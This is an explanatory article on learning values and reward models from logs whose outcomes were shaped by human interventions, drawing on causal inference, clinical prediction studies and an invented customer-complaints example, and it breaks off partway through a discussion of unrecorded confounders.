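# Learning values from outcomes already shaped by past human interventions

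## What does it mean to learn values from outcomes that people have already changed?

Value learning is a branch of AI research that tries to get systems to learn from data what people want. Researchers do this because goals written by hand leave things out. For example, an assistant whose only goal is to close complaints quickly can close them without resolving them. Developers instead collect examples of good and bad results, fit a "reward model" that scores new cases by how good people would find them, and train the system to earn high scores.

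Many of the examples come from logs, which are stored records of what the people or systems involved in past cases knew, what they did, and what followed. People have usually stepped in during these cases. For example, a doctor treated the patient, a supervisor took over the chat, or a reviewer rewrote the answer before the customer read it. An intervention is any such action, by a person or a system, that can change how a case turns out. Medical statisticians call this a "treatment". They have worked with such records for decades, and most of the subject's vocabulary comes from them.

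### Outcomes, comparisons and actions

A value learner can train on outcomes, on comparisons between responses, or on what people do.

An outcome is how a case ended, such as a customer getting a refund, a patient being alive after ten years, or a cup sitting in its holder. Outcome labels carry little detail. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each attempt at a task produced one label, success or failure, for a long series of movements.

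In a comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most reward models for language models start from data of this type. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the usual model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it puts the probability that a person prefers y to a rival y′ at

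P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities as they were.

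People's actions are also evidence of what they value. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, which is often implicit. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that this person preferred it to do nothing from that point on rather than what it was about to do.

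These kinds of data overlap. When a supervisor takes over a case, that action is a sign that the supervisor did not like where the case was heading, but it is also one of the causes of how the case ended. A learner that trains only on endings gets the takeover's effect but not the sign of disapproval. Comparisons have the same weakness when someone has changed the responses beforehand. If a reviewer edits the assistant's answer before the customer rates it, the rating applies to the edited answer rather than the original.

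### What a logged outcome measures

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) uses the records of 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant, to estimate the risk that a 50-year-old who has just started haemodialysis will die within ten years. The estimate is about 43% if transplants are as available as they were in those years, and 59–62%, depending on the method, if nobody receives one. The model was a deliberately simple illustration, with age and type of dialysis as its only baseline predictors, but the estimates differ because they assume different access to transplants, not because the model is simple. The 43% depends on how often the Dutch patients received transplants, so it would be incorrect for a hospital that transplanted more patients, or fewer.

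An outcome in a log is always of that first kind, because it measures how good a situation was with the help that people supplied. The 43% is the right quantity for a planner who expects the same help to continue, but it becomes the wrong one when someone withdraws or changes the help, or uses the figure to decide who should get it. Doctors, for example, use risk scores to decide whom to treat. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) point out in *Invited Commentary* that offering treatment to patients with high scores presupposes that the score is the risk without treatment, although some of the patients used to develop the score began treatment after the moment of prediction. In the simulation study *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, ignoring that later treatment made the predicted risks too low, so too few patients would have received treatment.

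When robots learn on the job, the problem can arise within a single attempt. Suppose a robot jams a cup against the rim of its holder, a person takes over and frees it, and the attempt succeeds. *TORL-VLA* (2026), a training method for robots with a sense of touch, points out that a standard value function (the learner's estimate of how well things will go after a given move) may rate the jamming move highly because the attempt succeeded. Conversely, Fang and colleagues note that when an attempt fails after a takeover, penalising every step also penalises the person's corrections. Nobody can separate the robot's actions from the person's afterwards unless the log shows who was in control at each moment. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore calls for records that separate autonomous, human and resumed segments, and that note what triggered each takeover and which action the robot had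 proposed.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians use potential outcomes to talk precisely about help that someone did or did not give. A potential outcome is the outcome a case would have had under a given intervention, whether or not anyone carried it out. The standard textbook, *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), illustrates this with two heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and dies within five days, but would have lived without it. Hera receives one and lives, as she would have without it. If Y is the outcome, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y^(a=1) with a transplant and Y^(a=0) without one. The transplant had an effect on Zeus, because his two potential outcomes differ, but not on Hera, because hers are the same.

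The log records only one of each patient's two possible outcomes, the one that followed what the doctors did. The hospital's files don't show that Zeus would have survived without a transplant. We therefore usually can't determine the effect on a single patient, so we try to estimate an average effect instead, by comparing the share of these patients who would die if all of them had a transplant with the share who would die if none did.

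Software agents are a partial exception, because a researcher can copy one mid-task and run it twice, which is impossible with a customer or a patient. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, did this with a language model that carries out household chores in a text simulation. They gave it an outdated view of its surroundings and then split the run in two. In one copy, the surrounding software refreshed the view, and in the other the agent carried on without a refresh. Over 106 tasks, an immediate refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points. When the agent's view had been correct all along, the refresh turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. A log of ordinary runs would record only one outcome per task, so a researcher couldn't tell whether a task succeeded because of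 the refresh or would have succeeded anyway.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining. For an AI assistant that handles complaints under supervision, a seeing question is how complaints turned out when the supervisor happened to stay away. A doing question is how complaints would turn out if the company kept the supervisor away. An imagining question is whether a particular complaint that the supervisor rescued would have ended well anyway. Logs contain data about seeing, but the assistant's value on its own is a question about doing.

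### Confounders and propensities

Comparing the cases that got help with the cases that did not is misleading, because people rarely give help at random. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with 20 invented patients. Of the 13 who received a new heart, 7 died (54%), and of the 7 who did not, 3 died (43%), so transplants look harmful. But 12 of the 20 patients were in critical condition, and the doctors gave most of the hearts to them. The death rate among critical patients was two thirds with or without a transplant, and among the others it was a quarter either way. The transplants had no effect on the risk of death, and the whole gap arose because sicker patients were more likely to receive one.

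The patients' condition is a confounder, meaning it influences both the intervention and the outcome. The propensity is the probability that a patient received the intervention, given the history up to then. In this example, it is 0.75 for critical patients and 0.50 for the rest.

Interventions on AI systems show the same pattern. In a user study in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. The robot made less progress just before takeovers than at other times, because people stepped in when it stalled. A stalled robot is also more likely to fail, so stalling affects both the intervention and the outcome. Users can also introduce confounding. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a language model with a reputation for it, and then rates the summary generously. The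 reader's taste affects both the choice of model and the rating. For comparisons between answers, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers more than lay users do. If the log does not record who is an expert, a reward model can wrongly treat the experts' preference for jargon as a general feature of good answers.

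### Three assumptions

Getting from a log to an average potential outcome takes assumptions, and three of them do most of the work.

1. *Consistency.* The logged outcome equals the potential outcome under the intervention actually given. It fails if the question concerns surgeons with at least ten heart transplants behind them and every surgeon in the records had done between five and nine.
2. *Exchangeability*, also known as no unmeasured confounding. Among cases with the same logged history, the intervention was unrelated to the potential outcomes. It fails if doctors prefer to give hearts to non-smokers and nobody wrote down who smoked.
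3. *Positivity*, or overlap. Every option under evaluation had some chance of being chosen in every kind of case where it would be used. It fails if doctors transplant every critical patient, because the records then contain no critical patient without a transplant.

The illustrations come from Hernán and Robins, who call the conditions "often heroic". When all three hold, the average potential outcome is identifiable, meaning that one can compute it from the distribution of the logged data, given enough data. When exchangeability is in doubt, the log alone can't establish the transplant's effect. The same data on twenty patients could come from a transplant that saves lives, if those who received one had more of some unrecorded risk, or from one that causes deaths, if the others had more of it.

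An analyst can sometimes find gaps in positivity by counting who received what. Exchangeability can't be tested from the log, because a test would need the outcomes that treated patients would have had without treatment, and the log doesn't contain them. Investigators can record more of what drove the decisions and argue that nothing important is missing, or they can assign the intervention at random, which makes exchangeability true by design.

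The assumptions can be stated for preference data in almost the same words. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the pair of responses as the intervention, and the person's choice as the outcome. Positivity requires that every possible prompt and pair of responses had some chance of appearing. No data set comes close to meeting this requirement, and the other two assumptions can also fail in AI training data.

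### An invented example: 2,000 complaints

A small example makes it possible to follow the methods by hand. All its numbers are invented.

An AI assistant handles 2,000 customer complaints, and a human supervisor can step in at two points in each. At the start, a coin toss decides whether the supervisor helps (A0 = 1) or not (A0 = 0). The complaint then either escalates (L = 1), with the customer angry and threatening to leave, or stays calm (L = 0). Early help reduces the share of complaints that escalate from 60% to 20%. Next, the supervisor looks at the state of the complaint and decides whether to step in again (A1), doing so in 80% of escalated complaints and 20% of calm ones. The log records whether the complaint was resolved (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0).

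The chance that a complaint is resolved depends on whether it escalates and whether the supervisor steps in later. An escalated complaint is resolved with probability 0.30 if the supervisor stays out and 0.60 if the supervisor steps in. For a calm complaint, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.95. Early help affects the chance of resolution only by changing how likely the complaint is to escalate. If every count equals its expected value, the log looks like this.

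| Early help (A0) | State (L) | Later help (A1) | Complaints | Resolved | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Escalated | No | 120 | 36 | 0.30 |
| No | Escalated | Yes | 480 | 288 | 0.60 |
| No | Calm | No | 320 | 288 | 0.90 |
| No | Calm | Yes | 80 | 76 | 0.95 |
| Yes | Escalated | No | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |
| Yes | Escalated | Yes | 160 | 96 | 0.60 |
| Yes | Calm | No | 640 | 576 | 0.90 |
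| Yes | Calm | Yes | 160 | 152 | 0.95 |
| **All** | | | **2,000** | **1,524** | **0.762** |

The three assumptions hold here by construction. Consistency holds because stepping in means the same thing every time. Exchangeability holds at both points because the early intervention depends only on the coin flip, and the later one depends only on whether the complaint has escalated, which the log records. Positivity holds because no row of the table is empty. The propensity of early help is 0.5 for every complaint, and that of later help is 0.8 or 0.2, depending on L. Escalation is a confounder for the later intervention because it prompts the supervisor to act and lowers the chance of a resolution. It is also a result of the early intervention.

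The company's dashboard would show 76.2% of complaints resolved, but this measures how the assistant performs with a supervisor who can step in. Suppose the company now wants to run the assistant alone, or to use the log to teach another system which situations are good. It then needs to know how well the assistant would do if nobody stepped in. That is the average of a potential outcome, Y with A0 = 0 and A1 = 0, over all 2,000 complaints, but the supervisor stayed out at both points in only 440 of them.

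## How does a learner mistake protected cases for safe ones, and why do accuracy tests miss it?

The simplest way to learn from a log is to ignore the interventions and predict each outcome from what people knew beforehand. Researchers working on pneumonia discovered in the 1990s that such predictions can be accurate and still be dangerous to use when deciding whom to help.

### The asthma rule

A research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well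 that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the rule would have treated asthmatic patients as outpatients, denying them the care that had lowered their death rate.

Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can see how each feature changes the predicted risk. Asthma still lowered the predicted risk, even though the model was the most accurate of the five they compared, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

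More accurate models have the same problem because the rule correctly describes the recorded deaths. As a model improves, its predictions approach E[Y | X], the average outcome of logged patients with features X under whatever care they received. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs E[Y^0 | X], the average outcome if the hospital sends such patients home. A model without the asthma pattern would predict the recorded deaths slightly less accurately, even if it gave better advice.

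The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one of the datasets. The researchers decided not to use them on patients because, although they knew how to correct the asthma pattern, they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk and recommended against admitting them.

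Each possible repair is incomplete. Deleting the asthma column is the easiest, but other columns among the 46 features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, carry some of the same information. Removing a correlated feature and retraining the model can also shift the remaining curves. A model retrained without the asthmatic patients gives them the risk of similar patients who don't have asthma, which is too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the model is readable, an expert can also set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. That can correct the direction of the effect, but the expert has to guess its size.

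Editing also requires someone to notice that a pattern is wrong. In the same model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but researchers on the 1990s project hadn't recognised either pattern. None of the repairs estimates how asthmatic patients would do without intensive care. The log can show this only if some of them went without it, as the positivity assumption requires.

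### Marks left by treatment thresholds

The asthma rule looked suspicious because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, search for such errors systematically. They start from the fact that doctors often begin a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. Two common intensive-care scores, for instance, have a threshold of 3.5 mg/dL for serum creatinine, a substance whose level rises when the kidneys fail. If untreated risk rises smoothly with the measurement, such a threshold can leave two kinds of artefact in the recorded death rate:

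- A *discontinuity* is a sudden jump or drop in risk at the threshold. It appears when doctors follow the threshold strictly.
- A *counter-causal non-monotonicity* is a risk that peaks and then falls as the patient's condition gets worse. It appears when doctors follow the threshold loosely and the treatment is effective enough to bring the risk of the sickest patients below that of patients with milder disease.

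The tests for both use a model like the one in the asthma study, built from decision trees so that its curves can contain steps. To test for a discontinuity, Lengerich and colleagues replace the step at a threshold with a straight line and compare how well the two curves explain the outcomes:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃),

where f is the curve with the step and f̃ the curve with the line. A large positive T favours the step. To test for a non-monotonicity, they look for points where the slope changes sign. They keep only peaks, because a valley usually marks a healthy range with danger on both sides. They also refit the model on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how uncertain each curve is.

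They applied this approach to pneumonia records from 78 US hospitals and to three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care stays at one hospital. The three versions contained 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations. In the pneumonia records, after adjustment for the other recorded factors, patients with a history of chest pain had more than 30% lower odds of death, those with asthma had 20% lower odds, and those with chronic lung disease had 18% lower odds. The asthma figure isn't independent confirmation, since both studies drew on the same collection of records.

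The intensive-care data contain similar reversals. The healthy range for blood sodium is 135–145 mEq/L. In all three versions of the database, the risk of death rose above this range but fell from 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the latest version, doctors gave more water and electrolytes at these high levels. For creatinine, the risk was highest at 3–5 mg/dL and lower above that, while the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. This reversal grew stronger between the second and third versions. Some other artefacts faded over the years. For example, jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, though one at 80 remained.

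The dips in risk coincide with increases in treatment, which suggests that treatment causes them. But patients on either side of a threshold can differ in ways that nobody recorded, and Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies are necessary to establish the cause. The tests also detect protected cases only where the protection produces a step or a peak, and the user has to know in advance that untreated risk has neither. They can't detect help that makes dangerous cases look less dangerous without changing their rank.

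### The same error in the complaints log

A learner could make this kind of error with the invented log of 2,000 complaints. Late help from the supervisor raises the resolution rate for both escalated and calm complaints. But the overall rate is 69.5% for the 880 complaints with late help and 81.4% for the other 1,120, so a learner that compares only these two figures would conclude that late help does harm. The comparison is misleading because 73% of the complaints with late help had escalated, against 14% of those without.

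A learner that ignores the supervisor's late help would score each state by how often its complaints were resolved. Of the 800 escalated complaints, 432 were resolved (54%), as were 1,092 of the 1,200 calm ones (91%). Without late help, the rates would be 30% and 90%. The learner ranks the states correctly, but it estimates that escalation lowers the resolution rate by 37 percentage points instead of 60. An assistant trained on these scores would be rewarded too little for keeping customers calm, because the supervisor's rescues mostly raise the score of the escalated state.

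A more active supervisor would also reverse the ranking, as happened with asthma. If the supervisor stepped in on every escalated complaint and resolved 95% of them, the logged resolution rate would be higher for escalated complaints (95%) than for calm ones (91%). The learner would then score an angry customer above a calm one.

Comparing complaints in the same state corrects the error here because the state is the only confounder. This comparison isn't enough if the question also covers the early help, because that help changes which complaints escalate.

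### Three evaluations with three verdicts

Developers normally test a model by training it on part of the log and comparing its predictions with the outcomes in the rest. But people's help shaped those outcomes too. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) uses more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show how much this matters.

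A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a call, which means opening an investigation into the family. The researchers wanted to help with this decision by predicting whether the hotline would receive another referral within six months if nobody investigated. They had over 1,000 features per call, including the allegations and the county's records on everyone involved. They trained two models:

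- The *observational model* learned from all calls. It estimates E[Y | X], the risk under the decisions that call workers actually made.
- The *counterfactual model* learned only from calls that workers had screened out. It estimates E[Y^0 | X], the risk without an investigation.

Training on the screened-out calls is legitimate under the three assumptions from the previous section. If T = 0 means no investigation, then

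E[Y^0 | X] = E[Y^0 | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The first equality follows from exchangeability and the second from consistency. Positivity ensures that the log includes screened-out calls of every kind to learn from. The choice of outcome also matters. Earlier work predicted whether the county would place the child outside the home, but placement can happen only after an investigation, so the log has no information about it for screened-out calls.

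Coston and colleagues then evaluated both models in three ways.

| Evaluation | What it compares the predictions with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Recorded outcomes of all calls | The observational model is better, and the counterfactual model overestimates risk |
| Control | Recorded outcomes of screened-out calls | The two models are about equally good |
| Doubly robust | Estimated outcomes of all calls if nobody had investigated | The counterfactual model is better, and the observational model underestimates risk |

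The observational evaluation counts some correct predictions as errors. If a family was at high risk and an investigation prevented another referral, the high score looks like a false alarm. Coston and colleagues give the example of a school that tutors only boys, all of whom then pass their exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise false alarms about boys. The control evaluation avoids this mistake, but it leaves out the investigated families, for whom the observational model does worst. The doubly robust evaluation covers everyone by combining an outcome model with weights based on the propensities.

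However, the doubly robust evaluation relies on exchangeability, just as the counterfactual model does, so it needs other support. Some support comes from a simulation of 100,000 cases in which the researchers knew both potential outcomes. Without treatment, 40% of the cases would have ended badly, and with treatment 4%. Since 55% received treatment, with riskier cases more likely to get it, 17% of the logged outcomes were bad. The observational evaluation again favored the observational model over the counterfactual one, although the true potential outcomes showed that the observational model was worse. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth. Even with the treatment decision added as a feature, the observational model severely underestimated the risk that treated cases would have faced without treatment.

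Social workers' later decisions provide another check on the hotline models. After an investigation, they can offer the family services or place the child outside the home, presumably when they see more danger. The observational model predicted placement with an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model with an AUC of 0.62. For services, the AUCs were 0.40 and 0.63. If each model screened in about half of all calls, as the hotline did, the counterfactual model would flag 73% of the cases that ended in placement, while the observational model would screen out nearly half of them. The observational model also rated more of the screened-out families as high-risk than families in any of the groups that had received help.

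If help worked best for the families in most danger, one would expect an AUC below 0.5. The check isn't conclusive, because placement reflects social workers' decisions rather than measuring danger directly, and 0.62 is a modest score. But the check doesn't depend on the doubly robust estimate, and it supports the same conclusion.

Fairness tests that use logged outcomes have the same weakness. In another part of the simulation, one group was more likely to receive treatment, but the original scores predicted untreated risk equally well for both groups. Coston and colleagues then applied a standard method that equalises error rates on the logged outcomes. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the original scores fell short of 1 by an average of 0.50 in both groups. After the adjustment, the average shortfall rose to 0.58 in the group that received more treatment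 and 0.64 in the group that received less, so the model became worse at detecting risk in both groups, especially the one already getting less help.

### Models that predict well while their use does harm

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a harmful model doesn't always lose accuracy once people start to use it.

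In their hypothetical clinical example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. It wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects, so it decides to reserve the therapy for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the therapy from the patients who benefit and still gives it to those who don't. The patients with fast-growing tumours now die even sooner, so the model separates the two groups better than before.

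The theorem covers a setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature that divides people into two groups. Before the model is deployed, either everyone receives the treatment or nobody does. Afterwards, only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome receives it. If the treatment never makes the outcome less likely in either group, the model's AUC can't fall after deployment. But if the outcome is good and everyone used to receive the treatment, the other group loses it, which harms that group if the treatment was effective for them.

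The proof is in the appendix of an earlier version, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023). With a single yes-or-no feature,

AUC = ½ (sensitivity + specificity).

When a model predicts the chance of a good outcome, sensitivity is the share of good outcomes that occur in the group with the higher prediction, and specificity is the share of bad outcomes that occur in the group with the lower prediction. If the lower-prediction group loses an effective treatment, it has fewer good outcomes and more bad ones, so sensitivity and specificity both go up.

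Suppose the supervisor used to step in late on every complaint, which resolved 60% of the 800 escalated complaints and 95% of the 1,200 calm ones. The company then trains a model on these results and has the supervisor step in only on complaints with a good predicted outcome, which are the calm ones. The resolution rate for escalated complaints drops to 30%, so 240 more customers go without a resolution. But sensitivity rises from 0.70 to 0.83, specificity from 0.84 to 0.90, and the AUC from 0.77 to 0.86. A team that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

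A falling AUC can equally be a sign of success. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is about to suffer a drop in blood pressure. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the drop never comes, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. In the setting of the theorem, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on what people did before and on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad:

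| Predicted outcome | Earlier practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (treat those likely to do well) | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good (treat those likely to do well) | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad (treat those at high risk) | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad (treat those at high risk) | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration is another common measure of accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among cases to which it gives a probability of 60%, the outcome occurs in 60%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if, for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect. A calibrated model therefore loses its calibration whether it improves treatment or makes it worse. In the complaints example, the model predicts 60% for escalated complaints,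 but the new rate is 30%. The gap shows that something has changed, but a calibration test alone can't show whether the model's use caused the change.

The theorem proves that harmful models of this kind exist, but not how common they are. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found such models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They leave continuous features and more varied earlier practices to future work. They recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly selected caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

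Retraining on newer records can make a model's predictions worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with a chance of at least 10%. Patients like this one go without it and die, and after retraining on their records the model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the model can't learn from these records that it would now save such patients.

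### Prediction under intervention

All of these failures come from predicting an outcome without saying what help it assumes. *Prediction under intervention* fixes the help first. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, define the target as

R^a(τ | X) = Pr(T^a ≤ τ | X),

where T^a is the time at which the event would happen under treatment strategy a, and τ is the period of interest. A strategy might be "transplant now" or "never transplant". Each gives its own prediction for the same person, so a doctor can compare them.

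Keogh and Van Geloven applied this to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The average predicted risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The model ranked patients reasonably well by their risk without a transplant, with a c-index (a version of the AUC for events over time) of 0.749. It ranked them much less well by their risk with one, at 0.561. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this difference.

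Testing such predictions is harder than testing ordinary ones, because many people in the data didn't follow the strategy. Testing only on those who did can mislead, because they can differ from everyone else. In a simulation where the model was correct, this made its predictions for "never treated" look worse than giving every patient the average risk. Keogh and Van Geloven instead stop following each person when they depart from the strategy, and weight the people who remain to represent those no longer followed. This recovered the true performance when the three causal assumptions held and the model behind the weights was correct. When one of these conditions was broken, the results were biased, although in one set of simulations they were still less biased than testing only on people who followed the strategy in 58 of 64 comparisons. Besides the features the model uses, the test data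 must record when treatments started and stopped and everything else needed to control confounding.

Few developers do this yet. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a review that found 13 studies on predictions under intervention, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed. The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* (2026) reports that most available models in its field still estimate prognosis under the care patients happened to receive. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI doesn't require developers to describe how treatment prompted by a model might affect that model's later performance.

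In the commentary *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue that it is an overstatement to say any non-causal prediction model may be futile or even harmful. In their view, a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, not to establish whether changing a risk factor would alter it. This is a fair defence of a model that only informs people about their prospects, and Balcarcel and colleagues make a similar exception for models that nobody uses to choose treatments. The defence doesn't cover a model that influences who gets help. For such models, *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) recommends basing the choice of model on a measure that takes the intended treatment into account, instead of ordinary accuracy on held-out data.

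### Reward models and held-out logs

Developers use a reward model to change what another system does, so the exception for purely informative predictions doesn't apply. Validating the model on held-out logs tests only how well it predicts results with the help people gave at the time.

In the complaints example, this can lead a developer to pick the wrong model. Suppose model A scores escalated complaints 0.54 and calm ones 0.91, which are the rates in the log. Model B scores them 0.30 and 0.90, which are the rates without late help. The table shows each model's expected squared error (lower is better) on held-out complaints from the log and on the same mix of complaints if the supervisor no longer stepped in late.

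| Model | Held-out log | No late help |
|---|---|---|
| A (scores from logged outcomes) | 0.149 | 0.161 |
| B (scores without late help) | 0.172 | 0.138 |

A developer who wants to run the assistant without late help should choose B, but A predicts the held-out log better. More held-out data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. A test that checks only which of two complaints has the higher score can't tell the models apart, because both rank calm complaints above escalated ones.

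Testing only on complaints that received no late help excludes the supervisor's rescues, but 86% of those complaints are calm, compared with 60% of the whole log. The developer would have to reweight them to match the log's mix. Reweighting works here because the log records what the supervisor reacted to. If the supervisor had also reacted to something unrecorded, such as the customer's tone of voice on the phone, the complaints without late help would differ from the rest in ways that reweighting by recorded state could not correct.

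The company could instead withhold late help from a random sample of complaints and test both models on those. For every 100 escalated complaints in the sample, it would resolve about 24 fewer than it does under current practice.

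## Why does ordinary adjustment fail for repeated interventions, and how does g-computation repair it?

Comparing complaints in the same state gives the right answer about the supervisor's late help. But when the question covers both points where the supervisor can step in, that comparison gives a wrong answer, and so does ignoring the state. James Robins, a physician, encountered the same problem with factory workers and published a solution in 1986.

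### Healthy workers stay longer

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) recounts that Robins testified in compensation cases, where he had to say whether chemicals at work had probably caused a worker's illness or death. Nobody could ethically expose workers to dangerous chemicals at random, so the evidence had to come from employment records. These records suffer from the "healthy worker survivor effect", in which people in poor health tend to leave their jobs early, so those with the longest exposure are also the healthiest.

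In an example adapted from Robins's 1986 paper, 800 workers are exposed to a chemical that irritates people but doesn't kill them. Of the 400 who take jobs with heavy exposure, the 200 in worse health soon quit because of the irritation, and 100 of them die during the study. Of the 200 who stay, 60 die. The other 400 work with moderate exposure, and 160 of them die. If an analyst sorts the workers by total exposure, the death rate is 50% for low exposure, 40% for moderate and 30% for high, so the chemical seems to protect people. Sorting them by the job they first took gives 160 deaths out of 400 in both groups, which correctly shows that the chemical has no effect on deaths. But this comparison only measures the effect of starting a job that many people soon leave. A regulator who wants to know what years of exposure would do needs to estimate the effect of the whole sequence of exposures.

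Leaving work causes difficulty because it is both a confounder for later exposure and a result of earlier exposure. It is a confounder because people who leave are no longer exposed and are also more likely to die. This is called treatment-confounder feedback, in which an earlier intervention changes a factor that then influences both later interventions and the outcome. HIV is the usual medical example, and *gfoRmula*, a paper on statistical software, also uses it. Doctors look at a patient's CD4 count (a measure of immune cells) when deciding on treatment, a low count predicts death, and earlier treatment raises the count. Escalation plays the same role in the complaints log.

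Robins tried his method on data on copper smelter workers in Montana. It found an association between their cumulative exposure to arsenic and deaths from lung cancer, where the usual approach had found none.

### Two wrong answers from the complaints log

Suppose the company wants to compare four fixed strategies: never stepping in, helping only early, helping only late, and helping at both points.

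It could ignore escalation and group the complaints by the help they received. Of the 440 complaints that got no help, 73.6% were resolved, against 65.0% of the 560 that got only late help. As before, late help looks harmful only because the supervisor gave it mostly to escalated complaints.

The company could instead hold escalation fixed, which removes the confounding of late help but makes early help look worthless. Among complaints without late help, the resolution rate is 30% for escalated complaints and 90% for calm ones, whether or not the supervisor helped early. The comparisons among complaints with late help also show no difference. Early help works entirely by keeping complaints calm, so comparing only complaints with the same escalation status leaves out its whole benefit. Because the coin toss decided which complaints got early help, the difference in the log's resolution rates,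 83.6% with early help and 68.8% without it, shows that the benefit is real.

The University of Oxford's *Time-varying confounding* describes the same dilemma for regression. Omitting the intermediate factor from the model leaves the later treatment confounded, but including it blocks the path through which the earlier treatment works. Hernán and Robins add that a more elaborate regression can't solve this, because regression itself compares cases with the same value of the factor.

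### A false association from an unrecorded cause

In the complaints example, holding escalation fixed hides a real effect. It can also make an effect appear where none exists if something unrecorded influences both escalation and the outcome.

Suppose half of the complaints are hard, because the customer has a more serious problem, and nobody records which ones. Among 1,000 complaints without early help, 450 hard and 150 easy ones escalate. Among 1,000 with early help, 200 hard ones escalate and no easy ones do. The escalation rates are still 60% and 20%, but the complaints in each state are no longer comparable:

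| State | Share of hard complaints without early help | Share of hard complaints with early help |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 75% | 100% |
| Calm | 12.5% | 37.5% |

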